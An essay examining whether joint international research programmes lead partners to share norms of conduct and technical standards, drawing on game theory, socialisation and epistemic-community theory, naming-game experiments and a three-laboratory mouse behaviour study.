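# Do Joint International Research Programmes Produce Shared Norms and Standards?

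## What the question means and what would count as an answer

International research collaboration is scientific work that people in two or more countries carry out together. Between 2000 and 2015, the share of the world's scientific publications with authors in at least two countries rose from 10.7 to 21.3 per cent, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *America and the International Future of Science*. Governments pay for such work because some instruments cost more than one country will spend and some questions need data from many places. Many scientists and officials expect collaboration to have the further benefit of leading countries to share rules of conduct and technical standards. The American Academy lists the development of ethical norms and scientific guidelines among its six reasons for the United States to collaborate abroad.

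In 2010 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science wrote that "scientific values of rationality, transparency, and universality are the same the world over". They took this back in the Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), conceding that leading scientific nations may not share research values and that collaboration is riskier as a result. Neither position settles whether joint research changes values. If values were already the same everywhere, joint research could not bring them closer. If they differ, it might narrow the difference or leave it unchanged.

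Anyone who designs a research partnership has to assume one answer or the other. If shared work produces shared norms, it makes sense to start a modest project with partners who disagree and let the rules develop through the work. Otherwise the partners must negotiate the rules beforehand, pay people to comply, or admit only those who already agree. *Bold Ambition*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' companion report on large-scale science, recommends that partners write a code of conduct jointly and that every party sign it, so it apparently does not assume that norms will appear unaided. Governments now face this choice in artificial intelligence. Government institutes have tested AI models together since 2024, yet the United States and China left AI out when they renewed their science and technology agreement, as the Royal Society notes.

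### Joint research programmes and their four forms

A joint research programme is research that institutions in several countries plan and carry out together under a common agreement. This is much narrower than "collaboration", which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences uses even for two graduate students who meet at a conference and go home with new ideas. The definition also excludes conferences and treaty negotiations, though people who argue that joint programmes produce shared norms tend to cite them. The Academy, for example, cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as a success. About 140 scientists, officials, journalists and lawyers debated the safety of recombinant DNA there, but they were arguing over rules and not running experiments together, so Asilomar is weak evidence about joint research.

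Joint programmes come in roughly four forms, and the need for agreement differs between them.

- In a shared facility, scientists from many countries use one large instrument. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has about 2,500 staff and serves more than 12,200 scientists from institutions in over 70 countries, by the count of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Because everyone uses the same machine, some agreement about measurement comes with the building.
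- In a distributed consortium, the partners stay at home and divide a task. Nineteen institutions in eleven countries make up the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, which switches off mouse genes one after another and runs physiological tests to find out what each gene does. Results from different sites combine only if the sites test in comparable ways.
- In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same thing to find out how far and why their results differ. Typically an organiser sends each laboratory a piece of one material, collects the readings and looks for the source of the disagreement.
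- In an intergovernmental expert group, governments appoint scientists to do technical work on a common mandate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the best-known relative of this form, though it mostly assesses published research. An expert group counts as a joint research programme only so far as its members actually do research together, for instance by running a trial of a measuring network.

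A programme's purpose can matter as much as its form. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health began in 2013 to establish norms for sharing genomic and clinical data. Any norms it produces are evidence that people can write norms together when they set out to, which is a weaker claim than that research produces norms as a by-product.

### Norms of conduct and technical standards

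A norm of conduct is a shared expectation about how researchers ought to behave. For example, colleagues will disapprove of a professor who leaves a doctoral student's name off a paper that rests on the student's experiments, whether or not a written rule forbids it. The Bermuda Principles, under which genome laboratories released DNA sequence before publishing on it, also expressed a norm of conduct. This use of the word follows the usual definition in political science, a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*). The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, uses almost the same definition and complains that policy discussions often apply the word to instruments that are not norms.

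A technical standard is an agreed specification for measuring, formatting or reporting something, whether or not a standards body has adopted it. Laboratories that all write dates as year, month, day, so that their files sort in the same order, have a technical standard. Materials laboratories also have one if they adopt a common test procedure after a round of measurements such as the VAMAS comparisons. A laboratory that writes its dates in the reverse order causes inconvenience, but nobody considers this misconduct.

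Norms and standards can overlap, since a community may come to feel that a careful researcher *ought* to use the agreed method. The distinction still matters because one may change without the other. Knill (2005), in the introduction to a journal issue on why countries' policies grow alike, reports an argument that governments adjust policy instruments and their settings more easily than the ideas behind them, though other contributors to the issue dispute this. If the argument also applies to science, a programme could give its partners a common file format without bringing them any closer to agreement on who owns the data. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences finds that research cultures differ on data ownership, authorship and the definition of plagiarism.

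Norms are also harder to detect. Finnemore and Sikkink insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, since otherwise any regular behaviour would count as proof of a norm. They look for justification, praise and blame. They cite the United States' explanations of why it had to keep land mines in Korea, which would have been unnecessary if it had seen no norm against mines. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that apologises for withholding its data is evidence for a norm of sharing. A laboratory may also release all its data only because its funder checks, without holding the norm.

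### Convergence and its five levels

Convergence means that the differences between partners' practices or rules shrink over time. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, measure it as a fall in the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, between two dates. Convergence is a result, unlike diffusion, which is the process by which a practice spreads from one place to another. *Transnational diffusion*, an overview of research on that process, points out that diffusion can lead to greater similarity but need not.

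A programme can bring its members into agreement while increasing differences across the field, so the choice of whom to measure can reverse the finding. Holzinger and Knill note that a subgroup may converge on a point far from everybody else. Suppose three member laboratories report 60, 70 and 80 for the same sample, six outside laboratories all report 70, and the members then agree on a procedure that gives 90. The members' spread falls to zero, but the standard deviation across all nine laboratories doubles from 4.7 to 9.4.

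How far a shared rule reaches also matters. For example, a rule that laboratories must deposit their raw data within thirty days might take hold at any of five levels.

| Level | What has changed | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Project rule | Partners deposit data from the joint programme within thirty days, because the programme requires it | The programme's agreement and its deposit records |
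| 2. Home policy | A partner's own institution writes the thirty-day rule into its policy | The policy before and after |
| 3. Home practice | Researchers at that institution deposit data from their other projects within thirty days | Deposit records for those other projects |
| 4. Spillover to outsiders | Laboratories that never took part adopt the rule | Their records, and signs that they took the rule from the programme |
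| 5. Formal standard or enforced law | A standards body publishes the rule, or a state enacts and enforces it | The published standard, or inspections and penalties |

Spillover in general means the spread of a project rule to the partners' other work or to researchers outside the programme, so it covers both the third and fourth levels. A rule need not reach the levels in order. A state can pass a law that copies a project rule while the scientists who wrote the rule ignore it at home. Success at one level also does not predict success at the next. Holzinger and Knill warn that a government's adoption of a programme is a poor predictor of whether it carries the programme out, and there is little reason to expect universities to be more reliable.

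Much of the evidence people cite for the claim is at the first level. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, MOSAiC, an Arctic expedition that began in 2019, required all participants to store their data in a central database, with public release on 1 January 2023. That rule is clear and useful, but it is not evidence of how the same institutes treat data from their other expeditions.

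### Other reasons why partners might agree

Partners in a programme may become more alike for reasons other than working together. Holzinger and Knill list several such reasons for governments, including pressure from a stronger party, legal obligation and separate responses to the same problem. Most of these have counterparts in science. Four rival explanations matter most here.

Selection is apparent convergence that arises because partners who already agreed joined, or those who disagreed left. In the earlier example, three laboratories report 60, 70 and 80, so the range, the highest figure minus the lowest, is 20. If the laboratory that reported 60 leaves, the range falls to 10, the standard deviation falls from 8.2 to 5, and the average rises from 70 to 75, although no laboratory has changed anything. If the figures were scores for the strictness of each laboratory's safety rules, a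 careless analyst would report that the partners had converged on stricter rules. Knill's definition avoids this mistake because it requires growing similarity across a *given* set, and the range across all three laboratories is still 20. This is difficult to apply in practice because a laboratory that leaves usually stops sending in its figures.

Selection can also occur when laboratories join. If three new laboratories that already report 70 join the original three, the range stays at 20 but the standard deviation drops from 8.2 to 5.8, again without any laboratory changing its practice. This kind of selection is probably becoming more common. The Royal Society observes that collaboration is shifting towards like-minded countries and political groupings, and programmes with like-minded members will look harmonious whatever effect the research has on those members.

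Conditional funding is money or membership granted only to those who accept a rule. Holzinger and Knill describe the equivalent among states, where the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund lends on condition that the borrower changes its policies. Unlike selection, conditional funding does change behaviour. But the change comes from the money, and a funder could perhaps have got the same result by paying laboratories that never met. The telling evidence is whether the partners follow the rule in work funded by others, or after the grant ends.

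Partners in a programme may adopt similar standards because of something outside it. They may face the same problem and independently arrive at similar answers, which Knill counts among the main causes of policy convergence. They may also be subject to the same law. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences calls the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation a major driver of constraints on data sharing in the life sciences. Two partners who tightened their privacy rules when it took effect in 2018 may have done so without learning anything from each other.

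The remaining possibility is that the partners agree only on paper, signing a text and then carrying on as before. Vague wording makes this easy, because almost anyone can sign a document that rules out very little. The American Academy complains that American scientists and their foreign collaborators too often rely on broad memoranda of understanding with few constraints.

### What a good test would need

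An ideal study would fix its list of laboratories before the programme began, measure what each did before, during and some years after the funding, and keep track of those that left. It would do the same for comparable laboratories that never took part, because outside causes affect them too. If the range among participants fell from 20 to 8 while the range among non-participants fell from 20 to 14, at most about half of the participants' improvement, 6 points out of 12, could be due to the programme. Choosing participants by lot from willing applicants would deal with selection bias. Governments rarely choose partners that way, so applicants who narrowly missed out may be the best comparison available.

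If the programme's rule spreads to outsiders, the comparison group changes too, so even this design will understate the effect where the programme has had the most influence. Evidence about the fourth level must therefore come from other sources, such as documents that show where the outsiders got the rule.

Few programmes lend themselves to such a study, so the evidence is of very different kinds. Theory can suggest which mechanism to expect and what traces it would leave, but cannot establish whether it operated. Experiments across laboratories measure the spread of results precisely, sometimes before and after a common procedure is introduced, but mostly for technical standards and while the organiser is watching. Archives can show who proposed a rule, who resisted and what changed their minds, which is often the only way to tell whether persuasion or money was responsible. But they cover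 one programme at a time, and historians may prefer the famous ones. An observer inside a collaboration can see whether people follow a rule when nobody checks, but rarely knows what they did before they joined. Surveys reach many more people, but record only what they say they do. Publication records cover still more people in less depth. As Dusdal and Powell (2021) point out in *Benefits, Motivations, and Challenges of International Collaborative Research*, co-authorship is a visible but conservative indicator of collaboration that leaves a team's working life largely hidden. To see more of it, they studied a team they had belonged to, using four in-depth interviews and a later questionnaire that drew five replies, and they say that the result does not generalise. Documented failures can refute the claim that joint research always produces shared norms, but a handful cannot establish how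 often it does.

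## Theories of why working together should, or should not, bring agreement

Partners may follow a common rule for several reasons, and the reason affects whether they will follow it beyond the partnership. A laboratory that adopts its partner's file format only because mismatched files are useless may drop the format when the partnership ends, whereas one whose staff have come to think the format better will probably keep it. Philosophers and political scientists developed most of the relevant theories to explain things like greetings, treaties and arms talks, so applying them to laboratories takes some extrapolation.

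### Choosing a common format

Suppose two laboratories want to pool their measurements, and each must choose a file format, A or B. Laboratory 1 already uses A and Laboratory 2 uses B. Each wants the formats to match but would rather the other converted. Each cell in the table gives the payoff to Laboratory 1, then the payoff to Laboratory 2.

| | Laboratory 2 uses A | Laboratory 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
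| **Laboratory 1 uses A** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Laboratory 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

If both use A, neither gains by changing alone. Laboratory 2's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it went back to B, and Laboratory 1's would fall from 4 to 0 if it left A. The same reasoning holds if both use B. So either agreement is stable, and nobody has to inspect the laboratories to keep it in place.

In the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account, as *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises it, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group. Some groups shake hands and others bow, and either greeting works as long as everyone in the group uses the same one. Conventions are therefore arbitrary in the sense that they could have been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise reports that most philosophical treatments include the idea that conventions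 are "up to us". This fits a date format well but a measurement procedure less well, because one procedure may be more accurate than another. Laboratories that discover this separately may adopt the same procedure without coordinating.

A stable agreement can still be hard to reach. Laboratory 2 should give up its own format, B, only if it is more than two-thirds sure that Laboratory 1 will use A, because its payoff is 2 if they both use A and 4 if they both use B. The same threshold applies to Laboratory 1 in giving up A. In the game's third equilibrium, each laboratory holds out for its own format two-thirds of the time. They then mismatch in five cases out of nine, and each averages about 1.3. Either would do better to settle on the other's format and receive 2. A committee that picks a format, even by tossing a coin, would help them both.

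The committee's choice still matters, because one laboratory gets 4 and the other gets 2. The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied similar contests between states in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He argues that relative bargaining power mainly determined how states resolved their disputes over the radio spectrum and international telecommunications. He grants that all of them would have been worse off without international arrangements. But many arrangements lie on the Pareto frontier, where no party can gain unless another loses, and he argues that national power explains the choice among them better than the shared wish to solve a problem does. The arrangements changed when new technologies gave states new interests and capabilities.

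Power can work in the same way between laboratories. Suppose Laboratory 1 has many other partners who use A, so that A is worth 3 to it even if Laboratory 2 uses B. Using A is now Laboratory 1's best choice whatever Laboratory 2 does, since it gets 4 instead of 0 if Laboratory 2 uses A, and 3 instead of 2 if Laboratory 2 uses B. Laboratory 2 then gets 2 if it also uses A and 0 if it uses B, so it chooses A. Both laboratories end up using the better-connected laboratory's format without anyone having to argue that it is better.

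So we should expect partners to reach the first level of convergence, the project rule, fairly quickly for technical standards that they need in order to combine results. Whether they also change their other work depends on the cost of running two systems compared with the cost of switching. If a laboratory would spend 1 unit a year converting files for the joint project, or 5 units once to rebuild its home archive, it will keep both formats through a four-year programme. It might switch entirely if it expects the programme to last ten years. Outsiders who want to use the pooled data have a similar reason to adopt the format, so a standard can spread to the third and fourth levels without anyone changing their opinion. Laboratory 2 would still prefer B, and may well reopen the question if its bargaining position improves.

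### The temptation to withhold data

Sharing data is a different problem, because a laboratory can gain by breaking the agreement. It might keep its own results back, use its partner's, and publish before the partner can. Here the payoffs to one laboratory depend on what the other does:

| One laboratory's choice | Partner shares | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| It shares | 3 | 1 |
| It withholds | 4 | 2 |
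| It withholds and pays a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without the penalty, withholding gives a laboratory 1 more than sharing in both columns, so it is the better choice whatever the partner does. Game theorists say that withholding *dominates* sharing. The partner can reason the same way, so both withhold and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they could get by sharing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. It makes a signed agreement to share data less secure than one on file formats, because laboratories that sign in good faith may still each find, a year later, that they do better by withholding.

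Suppose that a funder takes 2 from any laboratory that withholds. A laboratory whose partner shares then gets 3 by sharing and 2 by withholding. If the partner withholds, it gets 1 by sharing and 0 by withholding, so a laboratory does better by sharing whatever its partner does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the funder caught every offender, but with a penalty of 2 it needs to catch more than half of them. The funders of the Human Genome Project applied the same remedy in principle when they attached conditions on data release to their grants.

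*The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane, 1982) separates what makes states want common rules from what makes those rules easier to supply. Here, both laboratories want a rule because each would gain 1 from it, but they may have nobody who can inspect the data and impose a penalty.

The penalty changes what the laboratories do but not what they want. *Why Comply?* (Checkel, 2001) describes this pattern in much of the research that explains compliance by costs and benefits. In that research, states usually change only their strategies and behaviour, and they leave an international regime with the same preferences they had when they entered it. The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel adds that public shaming often works by the same logic, with disapproval in place of a fine. If so, a disapproving colleague could replace the funder in the table. In either case, we should expect sharing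 to stop roughly where the penalty no longer applies, either outside the grant or where the colleague cannot see. A funder might also require each university to adopt a written data policy, which would extend the rule to the second level, but without checks the researchers' other projects would go on as before.

Joint work can protect sharing without a funder. Suppose the laboratories expect to do a series of projects, and each will share until the other withholds, then never share again. If each project has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, a laboratory that keeps sharing can expect 15 in total. One that withholds from the start gets 4 in the first project and 2 in each later one, for an expected total of 12. Sharing has the higher expected total as long as the chance of another project is above 50 per cent.

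This is probably the best argument from self-interest for starting to work together before trust exists. But it supports only a narrow agreement, because each laboratory shares with a partner that can retaliate and has no similar reason to share with strangers. When both know which project will be the last, they have a strong incentive to withhold during it, and if they can foresee this, their cooperation may end earlier. Permanent mutual withholding is also stable in the repeated game, since neither laboratory gains by being the only one to share. Cooperation is harder to sustain in large consortia, where a member may not know who withheld what.

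### Changing what participants think right

In both games, what the laboratories want does not change. But people who expect joint research to produce shared norms often think that scientists who work together for years come to see some practices as right and others as wrong. This is socialisation, which Checkel (1999), in *International Institutions and Socialization*, treats as a learning process that ends in the internalisation of norms.

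Checkel distinguishes simple learning from complex learning, though the two are easy to confuse in practice. In simple learning, people acquire information and find better ways to pursue the goals they already had, while in complex learning the goals themselves change. A laboratory head who releases more data because she finds that early release brings citations has done only simple learning, and she would presumably stop if the citations stopped. If she had done complex learning, she would have come to think it wrong to hold the data back, and she might keep releasing them even when this put her at a disadvantage.

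People can also adopt a common rule without changing their beliefs. Checkel's later *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (2005) distinguishes strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion. The laboratories in the two games were calculating strategically. In role playing, people behave as their position in a group seems to require. A researcher may routinely follow a consortium's authorship rules while writing its papers, then go back to her department's habits. Only normative suasion, in which argument convinces people that a rule is right, gives a strong reason to expect them to follow it in their other work.

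The conditions for persuasion are fairly demanding. Checkel (1999) expects people to look for new ideas after a policy has failed or when they are uncertain what to do. In 2001 he compared how Germany and Ukraine responded to the Council of Europe's push for more inclusive citizenship rules. Incentives better explained the response in Germany, which had pluralist institutions and long historical legacies, while learning better explained it in Ukraine, a new state with more centralised institutions and many officials who were new to politics. He calls the study a plausibility probe, and two countries cannot establish a general law. Still, if the pattern holds for science, joint programmes should change new laboratories and young fields more than old ones with settled methods. Newcomers should then move towards the established members, with little movement the other way.

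The best-known case is *Social States*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston's study of Chinese diplomats in four security settings between 1980 and 2000, including the Conference on Disarmament and the talks on a nuclear test ban. In a review essay, Ambrosetti (2009) describes the puzzle as why a rising power would join arms control bodies that constrained it without increasing its relative power. Johnston answers that social interaction changed the diplomats' attitudes. He identifies three processes: mimicking, in which newcomers copy others; social influence, in which they respond to approval and disapproval; and persuasion. He concludes that Chinese officials made more cooperative and self-constraining commitments partly because of their growing contact with other delegations.

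This evidence is relevant because it comes from a field in which governments have strong reasons to resist outside influence. But the diplomats were negotiating and did no research together. Johnston also chose China partly because it was a relative novice in international institutions, as Olson (2012) notes in a review of the book, and on Checkel's account we should expect novices in particular to be open to persuasion. The case therefore makes it more plausible that contact can change minds, but it is weak evidence about an established laboratory that joins a consortium on its own terms.

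Socialisation is also difficult to demonstrate. In 1999 Checkel complained that scholars who explained changes by learning gave inadequate evidence for it, and that some missed the role of power. A weaker state may adopt a norm because a stronger one has in effect imposed it, and later describe this as learning. One mechanism can also follow another. In human rights research that Checkel discusses, governments first change their conduct under pressure, and officials may internalise the norm some years later. So a penalty at the start of a programme does not rule out socialisation.

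### Experts who already agree

Another theory concerns the governments that research partners advise, rather than the partners themselves. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), Peter Haas used the term *epistemic community* for a network of professionals with recognised expertise and a claim to policy-relevant knowledge. By his definition, members share values that give them reasons to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging knowledge, and a common policy enterprise. This excludes economists as a whole, whom Haas counts as a profession because they lack shared normative commitments, though a subgroup such as Keynesians could qualify. It would also exclude the members of most joint research programmes. Physicists can run a detector together for twenty years and still disagree about policy. In Haas's Mediterranean case, some natural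 scientists allied themselves with the epistemic community while sharing only some of its beliefs.

The theory starts with officials who face a problem whose causes they do not understand. They often do not notice how little they understand until a crisis or shock makes them look for help, although a scientific report can itself be the shock. Experts then explain the causes and the likely effects of different policies, which may change how the officials see their country's interests. Some members of the expert community take posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats, where they keep the ideas in circulation after the crisis has passed. If the same community advises several governments, those governments' policies may converge.

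In Haas's theory, joint research matters at an early stage, when the ideas of a national community can spread abroad through research collaboration, conferences, journals and informal contacts. The rest of the theory mostly explains how agreement among experts reaches governments. It therefore predicts convergence at the second and fifth levels, in official policies and in law, but explains less about how the experts came to agree. The theory also risks being circular. If shared beliefs define the members, an expert who changes her mind stops being a member, and the community will look united however many people have left. Haas suggests identifying members by whether their models contain the same key variables and equations. This makes membership easier to check, but the apparent agreement could still be a result of selection.

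Critics object that expert consensus may follow political interest, because governments may decide what they want and then find experts who will recommend it. Haas concedes much of this. Officials sometimes ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and can blame the experts if it goes badly. Funding agencies and career prospects also influence what specialists study. But he cites experts who held to inconvenient findings, such as corporate scientists whose conclusions about the ozone layer went against their company's immediate economic needs. He also argues that experts consulted for political reasons may still move policy towards goals the officials never intended.

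These replies show that experts can be sincere and stubborn, but not that the most convincing experts get a hearing. The objection can be restated without assuming dishonesty. Several groups of experts may each believe what they say, while politicians choose among them. Adler (1992) describes something close to this in the history of arms control. The supposed community was a collection of factions with some common ground against shared rivals, and political selection helped determine which of their ideas survived. In such a case, a historian who looks only at the experts who ended up advising governments will overestimate how much experts initially agreed.

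Even when a research programme brings experts to a consensus, their governments may adopt different policies or stop trying to coordinate. Haas notes that states have reacted differently to the same agreed evidence, citing work on the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin in the United States and Britain, and on the herbicide alachlor in the United States and Canada. In talks on international commodity arrangements, new knowledge led to a consensus that cooperation would *not* bring joint gains, and the efforts to coordinate collapsed.

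It is harder to say how often epistemic communities succeed. Haas asked for before-and-after comparisons of countries with and without an active community, but *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research had focused on groups of scientists and on single cases.

### Working together without agreeing

In the theories so far, partners need agreement or would benefit from it. Some sociologists and historians of science have asked whether partners can cooperate successfully without it.

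Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. The director, the main patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and trappers all contributed, as *Boundary Objects*, a short introduction to the idea, explains, and they came with different concerns. A trapper did not need to share the director's scientific interests in order to send him a useful animal. According to Star and Griesemer, in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, what connected such groups were boundary objects, things flexible enough to suit different viewpoints and robust enough to keep their identity across them. They distinguish four types:

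- A repository is an ordered collection, such as a museum's store of specimens, from which people can take what they need for their own purposes.
- An ideal type is a simplified description, such as a diagram or the general idea of a species, that fits no particular specimen exactly.
- Coincident boundaries are shared outlines with different contents. Two groups may use maps with the same borders, for example, and mark campsites on one and habitats on the other.
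- A standardised form makes people record the same details in the same way, even if they have different uses for the record.

A boundary object is loosely structured when groups share it and more tightly structured when each group uses it at its own site. Two laboratories might share a sample record with fields for place, date and species, and each add thirty fields of its own. If the shared record makes the joint work possible, neither laboratory has a reason to give up its own fields. Successful collaboration could even preserve the laboratories' differences by removing the pressure to settle them.

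The historian of physics Peter Galison reaches a similar conclusion in *Trading Zone*, where he argues that science is disunified. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders have different skills and standards, yet they work together productively. He compares them to two peoples who exchange fish for baskets. The traders need to agree on how many fish a basket is worth, but they may disagree completely about the wider meaning of fish and baskets. They also develop a simplified common language, or pidgin, which may grow into a creole that people speak as their first language. In a research programme, the equivalent might be a set of terms and procedures that the partners use only with one another. Doctoral students trained in the programme could then carry this hybrid practice into their careers, even if the founding laboratories keep their old habits.

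This work still relies on standards. *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts* (2007) points out that the concept of a boundary object depends heavily on standardisation, since the usual examples are forms, maps and other things with a fixed structure. It asks how groups that lack such structures begin to collaborate. It also notes that Star and Griesemer attributed the museum's success to two major factors, boundary objects and the standardisation of methods. Somebody had to design the museum's forms and get the collectors to fill them in properly, and the contest over format A and format B could arise there just as easily. Similarly, if Galison's traders can already agree on rates of exchange and trust that the baskets will arrive, they must share some expectations about conduct before trade begins.

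So these accounts are compatible with narrow technical standards, and even with a few norms of fair dealing. They differ from the other theories on whether cooperation needs or produces anything broader. In their loosest form, they are also hard to refute, since almost any partial agreement can be described as a boundary object. To be testable, they have to predict that partners' home practices will remain as different as before while their joint work succeeds.

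### What each theory predicts

Nearly all of these theories predict that partners will follow a programme's rules while it is running, so the first level does little to distinguish them. The informative observations come from situations where the incentives change, such as a laboratory's unfunded work, the last months of a grant, or a researcher's first job after leaving the programme. Several mechanisms can operate in one programme, so evidence for one row of the table does not refute the others.

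| Theory | How far agreement should reach | What should happen when the programme ends | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination, with power choosing the standard | Level 1 for technical standards; levels 3 and 4 where running two systems costs more than switching | Laboratories keep the format if others they deal with still use it | Partners who need compatible results, and know what the others will choose, still fail to match; or weaker partners regularly get their standard adopted without compensation |
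| Penalties and conditional funding | Level 1; level 2 if the funder demands a written policy | Compliance falls when money and checks stop | Partners follow the rule equally well in work that nobody funds or checks |
| Repeated dealings between partners | Level 1, among partners who expect to meet again | Sharing declines as a known last project approaches | Partners share as readily at the end, or with outsiders who can neither reward nor punish them |
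| Role playing and social influence | Level 1, in the programme's own setting | People return to the habits of their home institution | The same people follow the rule at home, where nobody expects it of them |
| Persuasion | Level 3, for norms as well as standards, with newcomers changing most | People keep the practice and take it to new jobs | Participants abandon the rule once it becomes costly; or similar non-participants change just as much |
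| Epistemic communities | Levels 2 and 5, where members advise governments or hold office | The policy lasts while members keep their influence, unless a crisis discredits them | Governments without such advisers adopt the same policy at the same time; or the experts' advice changes whenever ministers' wishes do |
| Boundary objects and trading zones | Level 1, for the few things that partners exchange | Home practices differ as much as they did before | Joint work stalls until partners agree on its purpose and meaning; or home practices converge although nobody required it |

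## Experiments across laboratories

An experimenter can decide who works with whom, or send every laboratory the same material with the same instructions, which helps rule out selection and outside causes. But the experiment usually ends when the results come in, so most of this evidence concerns the first level of convergence, the project rule.

### How strangers settle on a name

For Lewis, a convention solves a coordination problem, but this leaves open whether a large group can reach one without a committee to choose it. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) tested this with 510 people recruited online.

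In each round, the software paired two players and showed both the same photograph of a face. Each had 20 seconds to type a name for it without seeing the other's answer. A match earned each player $0.50 and a mismatch cost $0.25. The players then saw each other's answers and waited for another partner. They never learned how many people were playing, and they earned nothing for agreeing as a group.

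In some groups, each player had four fixed neighbours, and in others anyone could meet anyone. In groups of 24 with fixed neighbours, pairs soon began to match, but after 25 rounds their success rate had not passed 75 per cent, and no name had spread to more than 45 per cent of a group. Free mixing made the early rounds harder because players rarely met the same partner twice, but all the freely mixing groups of 24 settled on a single name by round 22. Freely mixing groups of 48 also converged, as did a single group of 96.

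Centola and Baronchelli explain this with a model in which each person remembers the names she has come across. When two people match, they forget every other name. When they don't match, the listener adds the new name to her memory. People who keep meeting the same few partners match quickly and then have little reason to change, so small clusters settle on different names, which compete where the clusters meet. When everyone mixes freely, no cluster can keep its own name, and a name with a slight lead is more likely to produce the next match, which increases its lead. About 95 per cent of the players' choices fitted these rules. In simulations, fixed networks of 48 players also converged eventually, but this took about 180 rounds when the links were random and more than 1,000 when they joined only near neighbours.

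If research consortia work at all like this, their structure should affect how soon they agree on a format. Laboratories that exchange samples and staff with all the others should agree sooner than laboratories that each deal with two regular partners.

Most programmes, though, have to displace an existing practice. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which ten groups of 20 to 30 people, 194 subjects in all, each settled on a name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always typed a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the others switched. One person could make the difference. In a group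 of 24, five confederates are 21 per cent, the largest share that failed, and six are 25 per cent, the smallest that succeeded.

The minority needed to overturn a convention varies in size, so the 25 per cent reported by Centola and colleagues does not imply that two laboratories can convert a consortium of eight. They themselves say that the figure is not universal, and in their model it depends on how many past meetings people remember. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) modelled group interactions and found that a very small minority can be enough if people seldom change their views. The merits of the convention matter as well. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which used language models in place of people, a larger minority was needed to overturn names that the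 models were more inclined to adopt from the start. Populations of one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, abandoned the weaker name without any committed minority. Laboratories choosing between measurement procedures are probably closer to this case than to one in which the competing names are equally good.

Naming a face is also very different from following a scientific norm. Centola and Baronchelli chose names because none had any advantage over the others, whereas a laboratory that already stores ten years of data in format B strongly prefers that format. The game rewards only matching, so players face nothing like the temptation to withhold data. A player who typed Emma after her group had settled on Sophia lost 25 cents but had done nothing wrong, and the experiment could not show whether anyone would come to think she had.

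*Synchronising institutions and value systems*, which simulates political opinions, warns against generalising between experiments on words, drawings and opinions. In the simulation, local coordination without an institution did not produce a shared opinion. The naming games therefore support the coordination theory for arbitrary formats and indicate that contact with many partners can replace a committee, but they provide little evidence about persuasion.

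### The same mice in three laboratories

Real laboratories can all follow one procedure and still get different results, a difficulty that the naming game leaves out. By the 1990s, researchers studying the behaviour of genetically altered mice often reported conflicting findings about supposedly identical animals. Many hoped that standardisation would solve the problem, according to *Role of Environment and Experimenter in Reproducibility of Behavioral Studies*.

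In 1999 Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek tested that hope in Portland, Albany and Edmonton. They compared eight strains, including one in which geneticists had disabled the gene for a serotonin receptor. Mice within an inbred strain are nearly genetic copies of one another, so genes could not explain why a strain behaved differently in another city. The three laboratories also matched their equipment, testing protocols and animal care. As *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes, every mouse went through the same six tests in the same order:

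- movement around an open box
- the elevated plus maze, a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones, which researchers use to study anxiety
- balancing on a turning rod
- swimming to a visible platform
- movement after an injection of cocaine
- a choice between alcohol and tap water.

The results supported much of what the laboratories already believed about the strains. *Gene-environment interaction in programming hippocampal plasticity* reports that genes accounted for between 30 and 80 per cent of the variability. But the testing site also affected distance travelled, behaviour in the plus maze and body weight, among other measures. For these, it accounted for roughly 16 to 33 per cent of the variation that remained after setting the other factors aside (effect sizes of 0.157 to 0.327).

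Some comparisons between strains depended on the site, which was a more serious problem than a constant difference between sites. Researchers could correct for a constant difference. If every mouse in Albany moved 10 per cent less, comparisons between strains there would still be sound. *Moderate Neonatal Stress Decreases Within-Group Variation in Behavioral, Immune and HPA Responses* recounts that, in the plus maze, the mice without the receptor were more active than normal mice in Portland, tended to be less active in Albany, and did not differ from them in Edmonton. Researchers in Portland and Albany could have followed the same protocol and published opposite conclusions in good faith. Crabbe and colleagues concluded that experiments on mutants may give results "idiosyncratic to a particular laboratory".

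The cause was presumably something the protocol did not mention, and there are many candidates. *Toward a Mouse Neuroethology in the Laboratory Environment* showed that the type of cage could change both the behaviour and the brain anatomy of mice, most likely because different cages exchange air differently and so smell different. A committee drafting a protocol could easily overlook that.

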